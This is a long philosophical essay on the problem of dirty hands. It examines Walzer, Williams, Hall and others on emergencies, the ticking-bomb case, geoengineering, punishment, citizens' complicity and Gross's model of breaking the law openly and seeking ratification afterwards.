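Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will destroy a continent in forty years, and the only chance to deflect it comes next year. It would be foolish to wait until the asteroid was close, because the danger is already certain and there are no alternatives. Imminence probably seems so important because near dangers are usually more certain than distant ones and leave fewer alternatives. A better test than imminence is whether the last good chance to act is near.

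Most distant dangers are much less certain than this. Suppose an official could reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in 100,000, but only by killing 1,000 innocent people. On average this would save 10,000 lives, so simply counting lives favours it. If the true reduction is one in two million, it would save only 500, fewer than the number killed. For a disaster that has never happened, nobody can reliably tell these two figures apart. Calling the disaster immeasurably bad makes the problem worse, because then even the tiniest reduction in its chance would seem to justify any crime.

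Walzer refused to put numbers on the danger in 1940, but he thought bombing German cities was more justifiable the more certain a German victory seemed without it. Leaders also need to know how much their measure will help. The British had excellent evidence that Nazi Germany was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that burning cities would defeat it. Many experts later concluded that heavier attacks on oil refineries might have ended the war sooner.

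Invented cases tend to leave out these doubts. In Walzer's torture case, the prisoner "knows or probably knows" where the bombs are, but most retellings drop the "probably". The philosopher Henry Shue, a strong opponent of torture, allowed in the 1970s that it might be permissible in extreme circumstances. Coady reports that Shue later called the ticking-bomb stories "dreamland", a distraction from moral judgment in the real world, and came to oppose torture in practice without exception.

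### When nothing happens

If leaders can't be sure beforehand, perhaps the result determines whether they were justified. Walzer finds this view, which he calls "a kind of delayed utilitarianism", in *Humanism and Terror*, by the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, a leader who does something terrible for a good end is gambling. He is justified and can stop feeling guilty if the good end comes about, but has committed a crime if it doesn't.

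Walzer agrees that a leader would feel relieved by success, but denies that success would justify him. If the leader knew his act was wrong, it is still wrong when things turn out well. His victims might absolve him on seeing the result, but "history has no powers of absolution". Results also have many causes, and a good one may be due more to luck than to the crime. Walzer also thinks that the anxiety of gambling on a good result does little to stop people from committing terrible crimes.

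Prevention also makes it hard to know afterwards whether the danger was real. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a plot exists, and they take a measure that would certainly stop it. No attack will follow whether or not there was a plot, so they learn nothing when none comes, and the chance that there was a plot is still 2%. The government can claim that the measure worked and its critics can claim that it was pointless. On Merleau-Ponty's view, nobody will ever know whether the officials are criminals.

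Better evidence about a danger sometimes arrives after people have begun to act on it. Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress. Albert Einstein said he would never have lifted a finger had he known the Germans would fail. It would be harsh to call the physicists' original decision a crime because of that discovery, since their fear was reasonable. The discovery did remove their reason for going on, but the project continued until the Americans used the bomb against Japan.

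It is therefore fairer to judge officials by what they knew, which alternatives they considered and what they did when they learned they were wrong than by how things turned out. Other people can check these things only if the officials kept honest records.

### Who made it necessary

Another of Walzer's objections to the atomic bombing of Japan was that American leaders had partly created the choice between invasion and the bomb. They defended the bomb as a way to avoid an invasion, which they expected might cause a million casualties on their own side. Walzer replied that they themselves were threatening to carry out the slaughter they wanted to prevent. They had insisted on unconditional surrender and had not tried to negotiate for less.

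Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, makes a similar complaint about climate policy. Geoengineering means deliberately changing the environment on a global scale. In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen revived interest in one version, which would put sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. Gardiner sets out the case for it roughly as follows:

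1. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have made little progress and probably won't make much more.
2. At some point people may therefore have to choose between catastrophic climate change and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad.
4. They will be able to choose it only if scientists start serious research soon.
5. So scientists should start serious research soon.

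Gardiner points out that people who plead an emergency, however persuasive they sound, are asking for an exemption from ordinary morality, and many of us would like one. He also reports a common worry that geoengineering research would weaken efforts to cut emissions and so help bring the emergency on, but he offers no measurement of this effect.

His point about time is stronger. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out without asking how it got there, but someone who only expects that children may fall in has time to build a wall. Governments that foresee a climate emergency can likewise invest heavily in cheap clean energy, stockpile solar panels or set up a programme to help refugees. The sulphate proposal might also create a permanent emergency. The particles disperse quickly, so stopping would bring rapid warming, and many scientists think that anyone who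 had released them for a while would have to continue indefinitely.

The choice would also fall mostly on people who were not responsible for the failure that forced it. Global carbon emissions rose by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005, after scientists had given clear warning. Gardiner argues that people whose moral failure puts others in a terrible position owe them more than an evil way out. They should help find better options, pay compensation and perhaps run greater risks themselves. They are even more to blame if they let the crisis develop because they knew others would step in.

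He adds that some justified choices may mar the life of the person who makes them. His example is the heroine of William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom the Nazis force to give up one child to save the other. If geoengineering would save many people but kill some who would have lived without it, those who ordered it might feel something similar. Forcing such a choice on anyone would be a serious wrong in its own right.

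None of this shows that a future government should refuse to use geoengineering if the only alternative were catastrophe. In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* (2013), Gardiner separates the question of what would justify geoengineering from that of the ethical context in which people would probably do it. A man who carelessly sets fire to his house may still have to break a neighbour's door to get his children out. His carelessness doesn't make it wrong to break the door, but the fire is his fault, so he has no excuse for not paying for the door.

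Coady considers a politician who inherits an unjust war and wants to end it. Leaving at once might expose innocent people to worse harm, so she may have to continue the war for a time. Coady thinks she then has a duty to change the conditions that forced this on her. She might reform the colonial policies behind the war, remove belligerent officials from the defence establishment and reconsider the alliances that helped to cause it. Without such efforts, he says, her plea of necessity "should ring hollow".

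After the danger has passed, other people can check whether a politician has met Coady's duty, even if they can't tell how great the danger was. Walzer's leader in the torture case is in much the same position as Coady's politician, since he took office to end a war that others had started. He would have to go on negotiating with the rebels after torturing one of their leaders.

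## Arguments about who should pay, and how

Even if the leader in Walzer's torture case finds the bombs, resumes his talks with the rebels and ends the war, he still has to answer for the torture. Walzer described three traditions of thinking about how he should do so, each represented by one writer: Machiavelli, the German sociologist Max Weber and the French novelist and playwright Albert Camus.

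### Glory, suffering and death

Machiavelli thought that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic must do terrible things. Romulus murdered his brother, and Numa, a later king of Rome, lied to the people. Machiavelli wrote that sometimes "when the act accuses, the result excuses". Walzer thinks he meant that people who like the result decide it was worth the crime, or simply forget the crime. He doesn't think Machiavelli meant that success makes murder right, since a ruler would then have no need to learn how not to be good. A prince who succeeds wins power and glory. He suffers only if he fails, and then he gets no credit for meaning well. Walzer objects that Machiavelli sets no penalty for the crime itself and never says what the prince thinks of himself afterwards.

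In "Politics as a Vocation", Weber described a politician who wants both to do good in the world and to save his soul, but can't do both because politics depends on violence. He knowingly gives up his soul and suffers for it ever after, even if he succeeds. Walzer values this self-awareness, but objects that the politician sets his own punishment, so nobody else can know how much he has suffered. Walzer wants other people to have a say, partly to confirm in public that the act was wrong and partly to limit the suffering, because he doesn't want rulers "who have lost their souls".

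Camus's play *The Just Assassins* is about Russian terrorists who kill in their struggle against the tsar. They accept being criminals, expect to die for it, and go to the scaffold happy. Walzer found this extreme, but thought it exaggerated a sensible doctrine, which he traced to the Catholic Church. Under that doctrine, a leader who commits a definite crime and undergoes a definite penalty then has hands as clean as human hands can be. The penalty needn't be death. In a footnote, Walzer quotes Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, who distinguished killing in war from murder but suggested that soldiers with unclean hands might abstain from communion for three years.

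Walzer preferred Camus's view to the other two because people must look closely at a crime to choose a fitting penalty. To set a penalty for the torture, they would have to ask how long it lasted, what the interrogators did, and whether they stopped once the captive talked. People can admire a prince's success or pity a leader's anguish without asking these questions.

Walzer compared the assassins to people who commit civil disobedience. Both break a rule because they believe they should, and both accept the consequences. But the state punishes protesters who break its law for moral reasons, while usually nobody punishes a leader who breaks a moral rule for reasons of state. Walzer admitted he could think of no authority to punish the leader "short of the priest and the confessional". Courts have occasionally tried officials for such acts, but courts enforce the law, and a leader can break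 a moral constraint without breaking any law.

Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, rejects the assumption, which he finds in both Weber's model and Camus's, that a good leader must suffer. His counterexample is Sartre's Hoerderer, who lies when he has to and is proud of his dirty hands. Walzer suspected that Hoerderer was another suffering servant of the people, but Tillyris seems right that the character is doing what he wants. Tillyris also worries that decent people will leave politics if it means constant suffering. He mentions Tim Farron, who resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats, saying he felt torn between his faith and his position. His argument seems stronger against Weber than against Camus, since a penalty imposed by others can fall on a cheerful leader as easily as on a miserable one.

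### Punishing someone for doing right

The usual reasons for punishing people fit cases of dirty hands badly. In *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'*, de Wijze (2012) makes the fullest attempt to find better ones. He points out that we normally punish people to stop them doing the same thing again, but if the leader did what was best, we would want him to do it again. We also punish people because they deserve it, but the leader did the right thing for good reasons. And if we punish him to express condemnation, we leave out the gratitude we owe him.

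Nick (2025), in *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?*, quotes Walzer's view of what Churchill should have said about the crews who bombed German cities. Churchill could have praised their courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done. Words can express both messages, but it is much harder to see how a prison sentence could.

Neil Levy, whose argument de Wijze sets out, thinks that punishing such a leader would be both incoherent and immoral. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

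1. People deserve blame only if they could have done something that would have avoided it.
2. In a true case of dirty hands, the leader had no such option.
3. So he doesn't deserve blame, even though he did wrong.
4. People who don't deserve blame don't deserve punishment.

Tamar Meisels agrees, saying that punishing someone who acted cautiously and in good faith, at the risk of his career and reputation, amounts to punishing the innocent. Roadevin (2019), in *To Punish or to Forgive?*, argues that citizens can't simply condone the act and should express their condemnation, for example by blaming the leader. If Levy is right, blaming the leader is also unfair.

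Walzer could reject Levy's second step, since the leader in his example could have stayed innocent by refusing to order the torture. But refusing would have meant leaving people in the apartment buildings to die, and it would be odd to punish the leader for not doing that.

In *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* (2019), Nick replies to Levy that politicians volunteer for office knowing that it carries such risks, so they act voluntarily and we can blame them. Her later article borrows Alan Wertheimer's example of a patient who will die without an operation. The patient has no acceptable alternative, yet doctors rightly treat her consent as voluntary. Nick is probably right that the leader acts voluntarily too, but voluntarily choosing the best available option is not a fault. She also warns that if we don't blame leaders, nobody will be responsible when officials leave people worse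 off. This is a good reason to make officials explain themselves, but it doesn't justify blaming leaders who aren't blameworthy.

De Wijze takes another route. He allows that the leader may not be blameworthy and offers three other reasons to punish him.

The first is catharsis. A leader who has done something terrible needs to atone, and if he did it in office he should atone in public, so that the public can forgive him. De Wijze borrows Stephen Garvey's four-stage account of atonement: repentance, apology, reparation and penance. De Wijze admits that only penance applies without complications, since a leader who would do the same again can't repent in the ordinary way. Catharsis might explain why a leader would welcome a penalty, but not why anyone may force one on a leader like Hoerderer, who feels no need to atone.

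De Wijze's next reason is that by accepting punishment, the leader shows that he recognizes the captive's humanity, even if the captive meant to harm others. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita's idea that an evil act involves the person who suffers it as well as the person who does it. De Wijze asks how else anyone could properly acknowledge the wrong. But the government could admit what it did, apologize and pay compensation, and the captive might well value these more than the leader's punishment.

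De Wijze's last reason is that people can be responsible for terrible things they didn't mean to do. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, and when he found out, he blinded himself and went into exile. De Wijze also cites Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child by accident. However, these cases support repair better than punishment. Oedipus punished himself, and we would expect the driver to do something for the child's family but would not send him to prison.

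So none of de Wijze's reasons quite justifies punishing an unwilling leader who did what he should. The penalties he lists are criminal trials, defeat at the polls, social ostracism, removal from office and resignation, and some are easier to defend than others. For example, a country could adopt a rule that any leader who orders torture must leave office, whatever his reasons. He would know the rule when he stood for election, and nobody would have to find him at fault. But losing office this way would be more like a burden of the job than a punishment, and it would not express the guilt that Walzer cared about.

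### Whether citizens share the guilt

Walzer hoped that the leader would overcome his scruples. If the voters hoped so too, it seems unfair for him to bear the consequences alone. Dennis Thompson argued that officials do wrong with our consent as well as on our behalf. Martin Hollis traced their authority back to the people and concluded, "When their hands get dirty, so do ours." Archard (2013), in *Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public*, complained that philosophers had said little about the public's part. He argued that the public's hands are dirty too, because it authorizes politicians to act for it in a division of labour that gives different roles different moral duties and permissions.

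In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coady replies that people who authorize someone to do a job don't authorize every means of doing it. Someone who hires a debt collector hasn't agreed to let him torture the debtor, even if nothing else would recover the money. Dirty-handed acts are also often illegal, or contrary to the policies the leader was elected on. Walzer's leader had campaigned against torture, so it is hard to see how his voters consented to it. Their approval afterwards would be much better evidence of consent.

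Coady is most convincing about citizens who dissent. He imagines leaders who torture an innocent child to make the child's radical parent reveal where a bomb is. Citizens who think a moral politician should do this may share the guilt. But many others will think nobody should have done it, and Coady finds it implausible that they share the guilt simply by being citizens. He says the same of those who think the torture was right and not immoral at all, which is harder to accept. If the torture was wrong, a citizen who supported it without qualms seems at least as complicit as one who supported it reluctantly.

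In her 2019 thesis, Nick proposes dividing responsibility more precisely, by asking whether each person could understand and foresee the outcome, acted voluntarily and helped to cause it. One of her examples is the bombing of Claudy, a village in Northern Ireland where three car bombs killed nine people in July 1972. The police suspected James Chesney, a Catholic priest, of directing the attack, but never took him in for questioning. According to a 2010 report by the Police Ombudsman, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, William Whitelaw, discussed the priest with Cardinal William Conway, and the Church moved him to the Republic of Ireland. The chief constable, Sir Graham Shillington, accepted the arrangement. Officials apparently feared that arresting a priest would worsen the conflict, which killed nearly 500 people that year.

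Nick holds Whitelaw responsible because he had the final say. She also holds Conway responsible because he could have refused to move the priest, and Shillington because he could have insisted on an arrest. A junior officer who wanted to question Chesney but accepted a superior's assurance that the matter was in hand bears very little responsibility. Nick also argues that Conway's part in the arrangement does not reduce Whitelaw's responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves.

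She criticizes earlier writers for treating the public as a single body. In her view, citizens share responsibility to the extent that they voluntarily take part in the decision or in the wider democratic process. Hardly any citizen in 1972 could have known about the arrangement, which the officials made in secret, so by her tests the public's share of the guilt must be tiny. Counting participation in the wider democratic process also seems risky, because a woman who campaigns against the government takes more part in democracy than her neighbour who never votes, but she is surely no guiltier of what the government does.

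### The punishers' own hands

Walzer ended his article by saying that we can't penalise a leader like Hoerderer "without getting our own hands dirty", and that we must then find a way to bear a penalty ourselves. Coady points out that if it is wrong, though right on balance, to punish a leader who did the right thing, the public is guilty of punishing him and must be penalised for that. But the public also did the right thing, so whoever penalises it also gets dirty hands, and so on for ever.

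The wrong done by each punishment might become trivial. If each punishment were a tenth as serious a wrong as the one before, and the first were a tenth as serious as the torture, all of them together would be only a ninth as serious as the torture. But nobody would ever finish atoning, and Walzer liked Camus's view partly because on that view people could finish.

Camus's assassins accept their punishment, and a leader could do the same. If he freely accepts a penalty that other people have set, he waives his right not to suffer it, so they don't wrong him by imposing it. If he refuses, Walzer has to say whether the leader deserves the penalty. If he does, the people who impose it do no wrong, and if he doesn't, Levy and Meisels are right that they shouldn't impose it.

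### Three separate payments

Punishing the leader, imposing a burden on the public and repairing the harm to the victim are separate responses to the wrong. Camus's assassins, for example, may die with clean hands, but their deaths do nothing for the widow of the man they killed.

People can owe repair without deserving blame. In a 2025 article, Nick uses an example from the philosopher David Miller, in which a careful pedestrian stumbles and knocks somebody over. He did nothing wrong, but he should be the first to help. For the same reason, she thinks officials owe something to the people they harm, even if Levy is right that nobody should blame them. She makes an exception for victims who created the emergency. On this view, the tortured rebel would have no claim to repair if he had ordered the bombings, but he could have one if he had argued against them.

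The leader often can't provide the repair himself, because he may lack the money or be dead by the time anyone learns what he did. Nick thinks the institution the leader served should usually take over the debt, so in practice the public pays. As Coady notes, de Wijze would require even dissenting citizens to contribute, perhaps through higher taxes. Coady finds this somewhat plausible, but he separates responsibility for a wrong from responsibility to remedy it, so a dissenter can owe part of the cost without being guilty. The $4.8 million for the 400 people detained to stop a plot would cost each of ten million taxpayers 48 cents. A taxpayer who had marched against the detention could pay that without admitting guilt, and the minister who ordered the detention would pay no more than anyone else.

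In the Claudy case, the survivors and bereaved families fought a long legal battle before the government and the police paid them compensation. The settlement was confidential and included no admission of liability. Whitelaw, Conway and Shillington had all died before the Ombudsman's report came out, so none of them had to answer publicly for their part in the case.

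## Arguments about whether the idea restrains leaders or tempts them

Leaders who do wrong to prevent a disaster are rarely punished, as in the Claudy case, so the idea of dirty hands has to restrain them mainly through their own consciences and the people around them. Defenders think that leaders who accept the idea will do wrong less often than leaders who believe that a good enough result means they did nothing wrong. Critics think that it gives leaders a flattering reason to go ahead.

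Neither claim settles whether a leader who does a justified wrong is really guilty, since a belief's effects don't determine whether it is true. But the effects matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to teach the idea to future officials.

### Reluctance

Williams makes the best-known argument that the idea restrains leaders in *Politics and Moral Character*. He thought that only politicians who are reluctant to do something nasty even when it is necessary have much chance of avoiding it when it is unnecessary.

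Williams's main reason was that nobody has a disposition just to get things right every time. Good judgement depends on habits of feeling, and he called a habit of reluctance "an essential obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable". In a group, good judgement also depends on which objections people can raise without looking foolish. Williams had known a politician who dismissed moral arguments by saying "that is not a serious political argument". The colleagues of a man like that would soon learn to keep quiet, and nobody would mention a captive's rights, whether or not the torture was necessary.

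He also thought reluctance was the correct response to a necessary wrong, because the act does real moral harm and its victims can justly complain. He had no interest in leaders who are as ruthless as anyone else but unhappy about it, writing that "sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians."

Most of Williams's examples are everyday acts, such as lying, breaking promises and making pacts with unpleasant allies. These come up often enough for politicians to form habits about them. A leader may have to decide about torture only once, so any useful reluctance would have to carry over from smaller matters. Williams does discuss murder and torture at the end of his essay, where he rejects the principle that people shouldn't order anything they wouldn't be prepared to do themselves. He points out that someone prepared to torture a prisoner personally might be "far too willing" to order it.

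Walzer argued for restraint because politicians can never be sure that breaking a rule is the best way to get the results they want. He didn't want them to break rules "too quickly or too often", and he thought it important that they value the rules properly. Since there is no executioner to punish them, other people have to uphold the value of the rules through moral argument and political activity. A leader's guilt about torture may therefore depend partly on whether the people around him keep saying that torture is wrong.

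### Guilt that is only useful

Utilitarians such as Hare can welcome guilt too, because a leader who feels guilty about breaking a rule will wait to break it until disaster is close and almost certain. Walzer saw why such guilt would be useful but doubted that anyone who accepted Hare's account of it would keep feeling it.

He imagined a moral philosopher explaining the account to a man who feels guilty. If the man is the leader who ordered the torture, the philosopher tells him that he did nothing wrong and that his guilt is a valuable habit that stops people from breaking rules too easily. If the leader accepts this, he no longer has any reason to feel guilty, and the feeling will probably fade, along with whatever restraint it provided. The utilitarian account therefore does the most good when politicians don't believe it.

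Walzer added that guilt is painful, so utilitarians who encourage it in a leader they consider innocent want an innocent man to suffer for other people's benefit.

The first objection may overstate how closely feelings follow beliefs. Many people who know that flying is safe are still frightened on every flight, and Walzer allowed that some people might go on feeling a "superstitious anxiety" after agreeing that they were innocent. The guilt of Walzer's own leader may also fade, because he believes both that he is guilty and that he did what he ought to have done. If the torture worked, thousands of grateful people will remind him that he did what he ought to have done, and hardly anyone will remind him of his guilt, so it may not outlast the utilitarian's.

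### Hall's case against the theory

The political theorist Edward Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, argues that the theory of dirty hands is likely to make political conduct less responsible. He begins with Williams's question about political philosophy in general: who needs to know this, and for what purpose? Williams distinguished a work's listener, whom the author appears to address, from its audience, whom the author expects to learn from it. Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* as though advising a ruler, but Williams thought he meant to teach a much wider public about politics.

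The theory of dirty hands might be meant to advise politicians or to help citizens judge them. Hall thinks that responsible politicians and responsible citizens would resist the theory, and that the rest of us should want them to.

He limits his argument to grave violence, rather than shabby deals with ward bosses, and leaves aside whether an act can be both right and wrong. He accepts that people can imagine cases in which only a terrible violation of someone's rights would prevent something worse. He also distinguishes his argument from the view that philosophers should withhold a true theory if wicked politicians might abuse it.

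#### Politicians

Suppose the security services ask a leader to authorize torture to find a bomb. They will tell her that this time it really is necessary, as Hall remarks officials always do. A responsible leader will know how often such claims have been false. Hall quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar, who in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) called necessity the "usual excuse for our most unspeakable public acts" and asked how genuine it was. Her heroes, the French writers Montaigne and Montesquieu, knew that states have pressing needs but thought much of what rulers did in the name of those needs was "merely princely wilfulness".

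The leader also has reasons to distrust herself. Hall follows Weber in seeing vanity as the main threat to responsible politics, because power lets people feel that they are steering history. Saving a city would bring her glory, and even a decent wish for glory could distort her judgement. Hall calls the theory of dirty hands seductive because its defenders add the appeal of martyrdom, presenting leaders who do wrong for the public good as people who "choose to ruin themselves for the rest of us". He cites the writer Ariel Dorfman, who observed that torturers generally see themselves as patriots who lose some sleep to protect an ignorant majority. Most of them were wrong about their duty, unless most torture really was necessary.

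Hall also worries about leaders who decide privately that an end justifies the means. Public institutions exist partly to protect people from the bad judgement of individuals, so a leader who bypasses them should be sure that the results will justify doing so. Hall thinks honest leaders would admit that they can hardly ever predict this.

Walzer and Williams could accept most of this. Hall's leader is as reluctant as they would want, and he allows that she might still decide that hers is one of the very rare cases. He disagrees with them about how the theory would affect her reluctance. Williams thought it would help her to know that a justified wrong is still a wrong. Hall fears that she will give in more easily if she believes that refusing to do wrong can be a failure of duty. His fear is a prediction based on how responsible people would think, and he gives no examples of leaders whom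 the theory misled. Vanity can also make a leader refuse to do wrong, as when she lets people die to keep her reputation spotless, and Hall agrees that such a leader can be self-indulgent.

#### Citizens

Hall's argument about citizens starts from the liberal fear of arbitrary power. Responsible citizens watch their leaders closely and are suspicious when leaders try to escape the limits on their power, without concluding that politics can do no good. Many politicians would prefer a more trusting public and would benefit if voters came to believe that a good leader can't be squeamish about violence. Thoughtful voters will notice this. If voters accept the theory anyway, Hall expects them to demand less of their leaders, who will then be freer to harm the people the rules protect.

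Defenders of the theory can reply that citizens might distrust leaders beforehand and still use the theory afterwards. It could help them judge whether a leader chose the lesser evil or simply committed a crime, and whether to punish him. Hall answers that citizens would need detailed information to make that judgement, and that real democracies are too secretive to provide it. The theory might help imaginary citizens of a much more open country. If its lesson is that governments should be more open, he says, that lesson is neither new nor specific to dirty hands.

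The Claudy case supports him, since the Ombudsman's report on the arrangement over the priest came out 38 years after the bombing. An absolute ban would also be easier for citizens to apply, because they would only need to know that the leader had ordered torture. But this reply leaves an important part of Walzer's view intact, because if the leader is guilty either way, citizens can demand an admission and some repair without first settling whether the torture was necessary.

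Hall concludes that people who want responsible politics may have good reason to stop thinking in terms of dirty hands almost entirely. This conclusion seems too strong without evidence that such thinking does harm, but his doubts about claims of necessity don't depend on it.

### The ticking-bomb story

In most versions of the ticking-bomb story, the reader has to assume that torture will find the bomb, which Hall calls "cartoonish". Both philosophers and politicians use the story. Hall notes that Boris Johnson, Theresa May, Philip Hammond and Amber Rudd invoked it before the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee when discussing whether officials might authorize torture or other cruel treatment.

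Henry Shue (2006) objected in *Torture in Dreamland* that the story assumes the police have caught the right person and that he will quickly tell the truth. In practice, officials can only suspect that they have the right person, and torture produces a great deal of false information. The story also assumes that officials can torture well the first time they try, but Shue wrote that "practitioners who do not practice will not be very good at what they do".

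The political theorist Demetris Tillyris (2015) argues in *‘Learning how not to be good’* that if torture is to remain illegal but possible in an emergency, as some defenders of dirty hands want, the state would need a secret group of trained torturers. The torturers would presumably have to practise on somebody, and the leader would dirty his hands again by keeping them secret.

In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2005) explains why the ticking-bomb story appeals even to people who hate cruelty. He lists five purposes for which people have used torture: the pleasure of victory, terror, punishment, extracting confessions and gathering intelligence. Liberals, in a broad sense that includes most American conservatives, reject the first four because each resembles tyranny. Gathering intelligence is different because it can prevent future harm. Liberals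 can then imagine decent torturers who hate what they have to do, and torture to save lives "seems almost heroic". Luban calls this way of thinking a dangerous delusion.

Luban calls the story's assumptions "intellectual fraud" because people use their reactions to a single emergency to justify a permanent practice of torture, with its own procedures. This criticism is fair to Dershowitz, who proposed torture warrants, but less fair to Walzer, who refused to write even one exception into the rule. However, Luban's almost heroic torturer closely resembles Walzer's leader, and readers may remember how admirable the leader is and forget that he is guilty.

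The story also has defenders. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff rebuts Luban and Shue in detail and uses extravagant cases to show that no kind of act is always wrong, according to *On the Ethics of Torture*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An unlikely story can serve that purpose, since one possible exception refutes an absolute rule. But it doesn't show how often officials will face such a case, or whether they will recognize it.

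### A thousand alarms

Suppose that, over many years, officials warn their leaders about hidden bombs 1,000 times, each time asking permission to torture a captive. Only 20 of the bombs exist. The leaders are fairly good judges, so they approve 90% of the requests when there is a bomb and only 10% when there isn't.

They therefore act on 18 of the 20 real alarms and on 98 of the 980 false ones. Only 18 of their 116 interventions, or about 16%, are warranted. Even that figure is too high if torture is not warranted every time there is a bomb. If torture led to the bomb in only half of those 18 cases, it would achieve something in nine cases out of 116, or about 8%. Yet in all 116 cases the leader could sincerely believe that he was in the position of Walzer's leader.

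These figures support Hall's advice to be very sceptical about necessity. When real dangers are rare, even leaders with good judgement will usually be wrong when they act. To be right in half of their interventions while still catching 18 bombs, they would have to act on fewer than 2% of the false alarms.

But the figures don't refute the dirty hands view, which doesn't imply that leaders are usually right when they claim necessity. They don't even show that the leaders should have refused in the other 98 cases. The minister who detained 400 people acted on a 2% chance of a plot, and the number of lives at risk seemed to justify the detentions. Williams saw the danger that such reasoning could lead officials to violate people's rights "for the sake of an outside chance".

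The example also doesn't show that the idea of dirty hands causes the mistakes. Leaders who had never heard of it might act on 5% or 30% of false alarms. A critic would have to show that accepting the idea makes leaders act on more false alarms than they otherwise would.

If guilt made leaders half as likely to act on any alarm, real or false, they would act on nine real alarms and 49 false ones. They would torture 58 fewer people but miss nine more bombs, and still only about 16% of their interventions would be warranted. If guilt instead made them check the evidence more carefully, they might act on 16 real alarms and 20 false ones, and 44% would be warranted. Williams's argument therefore works only if reluctance improves leaders' judgement as well as making them act less often.

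### The next time

Tillyris complains that philosophers treat dirty hands as a single crisis in an otherwise clean life, when political careers are long. If Walzer's candidate makes his deal with the ward boss and wins, he must then decide whether to keep his side of the bargain and whether to make another deal at the next election. Drawing on the philosopher János Kis, Tillyris argues that the politician has less to lose by each new wrong, because he has already lost his innocence, and more to lose by refusing, because he now holds office.

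Tillyris therefore expects politicians to get used to doing wrong rather than suffer more each time. He quotes Shklar, who thought the tormented leader was a fantasy that appealed to intellectuals because they like to see dirty hands as a "peculiarly shaking, personal, and spectacular crisis". Tillyris thinks politics requires certain vices, so he doesn't conclude that politicians should keep their hands clean. But if he is right about habit, guilt will restrain experienced leaders least, and they often make the gravest decisions.

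Admitting the wrong in public might prevent this. When evidence of the torture of prisoners in Iraq came out, John Q (2004) argued in *The ticking bomb problem*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, that someone who tortures a prisoner in the belief that it is justified should confess at once. He reasoned that confessing does less to undermine the law than getting away with it. A prompt confession would also let other people check whether there had been a bomb while the evidence was still fresh.

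Leaders have good reasons not to confess. Tillyris points out that rivals can use an admission against them and the most likely penalty is losing office. The British government publicly denied attacking civilians while it bombed German cities. Polls during the war found that at least 46% of the population opposed such attacks. Britain later declined to honour Arthur Harris, who had led the bombing, and Walzer took this as a sort of national admission of guilt. Tillyris thinks the government made a scapegoat of Harris, who had defended the bombing openly. Tillyris's reading seems better, because a government that admits its guilt should at least say who approved the policy.

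Williams thought that instant scrutiny of politicians could encourage hypocrisy and lead to "competition in pre-emptive press releases". A leader who expects the facts to come out might apologize early and movingly, mainly to control their public image.

Penalties have a similar problem. On Camus's view, which Walzer preferred, the leader's hands are clean again once he has been punished. A leader who knows in advance that an apology and a resignation will settle the matter may accept those penalties and order torture anyway. A much harsher penalty might deter him better, but it would also give him more reason to hide what he did.

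### Claims that evidence could test

Philosophers on both sides make assumptions about how people behave, and evidence can test them. People who expect the idea of dirty hands to restrain leaders rely on some or all of these claims:

- Guilt reduces repetition. Leaders who feel guilty after breaking a moral constraint should break it less often later than leaders in similar positions who feel that they did nothing wrong.
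- Expected penalties deter. Officials who expect to answer for a breach should commit fewer of them, and should give up the least necessary ones first.
- Open admission protects the rule. Officials and citizens should support the rule more firmly after a leader admits breaking it than after a leader hides the breach or denies that it was wrong.

People who expect it to tempt leaders rely on different claims:

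- Paying a price makes the next breach easier. People who have apologized, paid compensation or done penance should be more willing to repeat the act than people who still feel that they owe something. This could be true even if guilt restrains people, because making amends may relieve the guilt.
- The image of noble sacrifice attracts. People who hear about a leader who nobly accepts guilt for the sake of others should be more willing to approve the act, or to do it themselves, than people who hear the same facts without that description.

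## The legal record: breaking the law openly and seeking approval afterwards

Walzer could think of no authority, short of a priest, to punish a leader with dirty hands. In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) assigns that role to the public. Under his Extra-Legal Measures model, officials in a grave emergency may deliberately break the law, but they must not pretend the law permits it. They have to admit what they did and wait to see whether the public will forgive them.

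Gross assumes that emergencies call for extraordinary responses, that constitutional arguments have never held governments back much in a crisis, and that measures adopted in a crisis tend to stay in the law afterwards. He thinks these assumptions create problems for both of the usual approaches. Some lawyers want ordinary law to apply unchanged, which he finds naive or hypocritical because governments will do what they think necessary anyway. Others want to stretch the law or pass special statutes, and he fears that the resulting exceptions will spread to ordinary cases.

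### How the model works

Gross imagines a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. The police hold the woman who planted it and are certain that she will reveal where it is only under torture. He expects them to torture her whatever the law says. Afterwards they will probably deny it, call it something milder, or argue that necessity made it legal. He would like this to happen instead:

1. The law bans torture without exception, and judges don't invent exceptions.
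2. Investigators who believe that torture is necessary to save the public break the law, knowing that it is a crime.
3. They disclose fully what they did and why.
4. The public, directly or through its representatives, decides whether to approve the act after the event, which Gross calls ratification.
5. If the public refuses, or never decides, the investigators may lose their jobs, face lawsuits or go to prison.

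The public and its institutions can ratify an official's unlawful act in several ways. A legislature can pass an indemnity act, which frees officials from liability for unlawful acts they have already committed. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, juries can refuse to convict, and a president can issue a pardon. Re-electing a leader who authorized the torture also counts as ratification if the torture was a major issue in the election. None of these has to make the torture lawful, and Gross adds that the woman might still be able to claim compensation.

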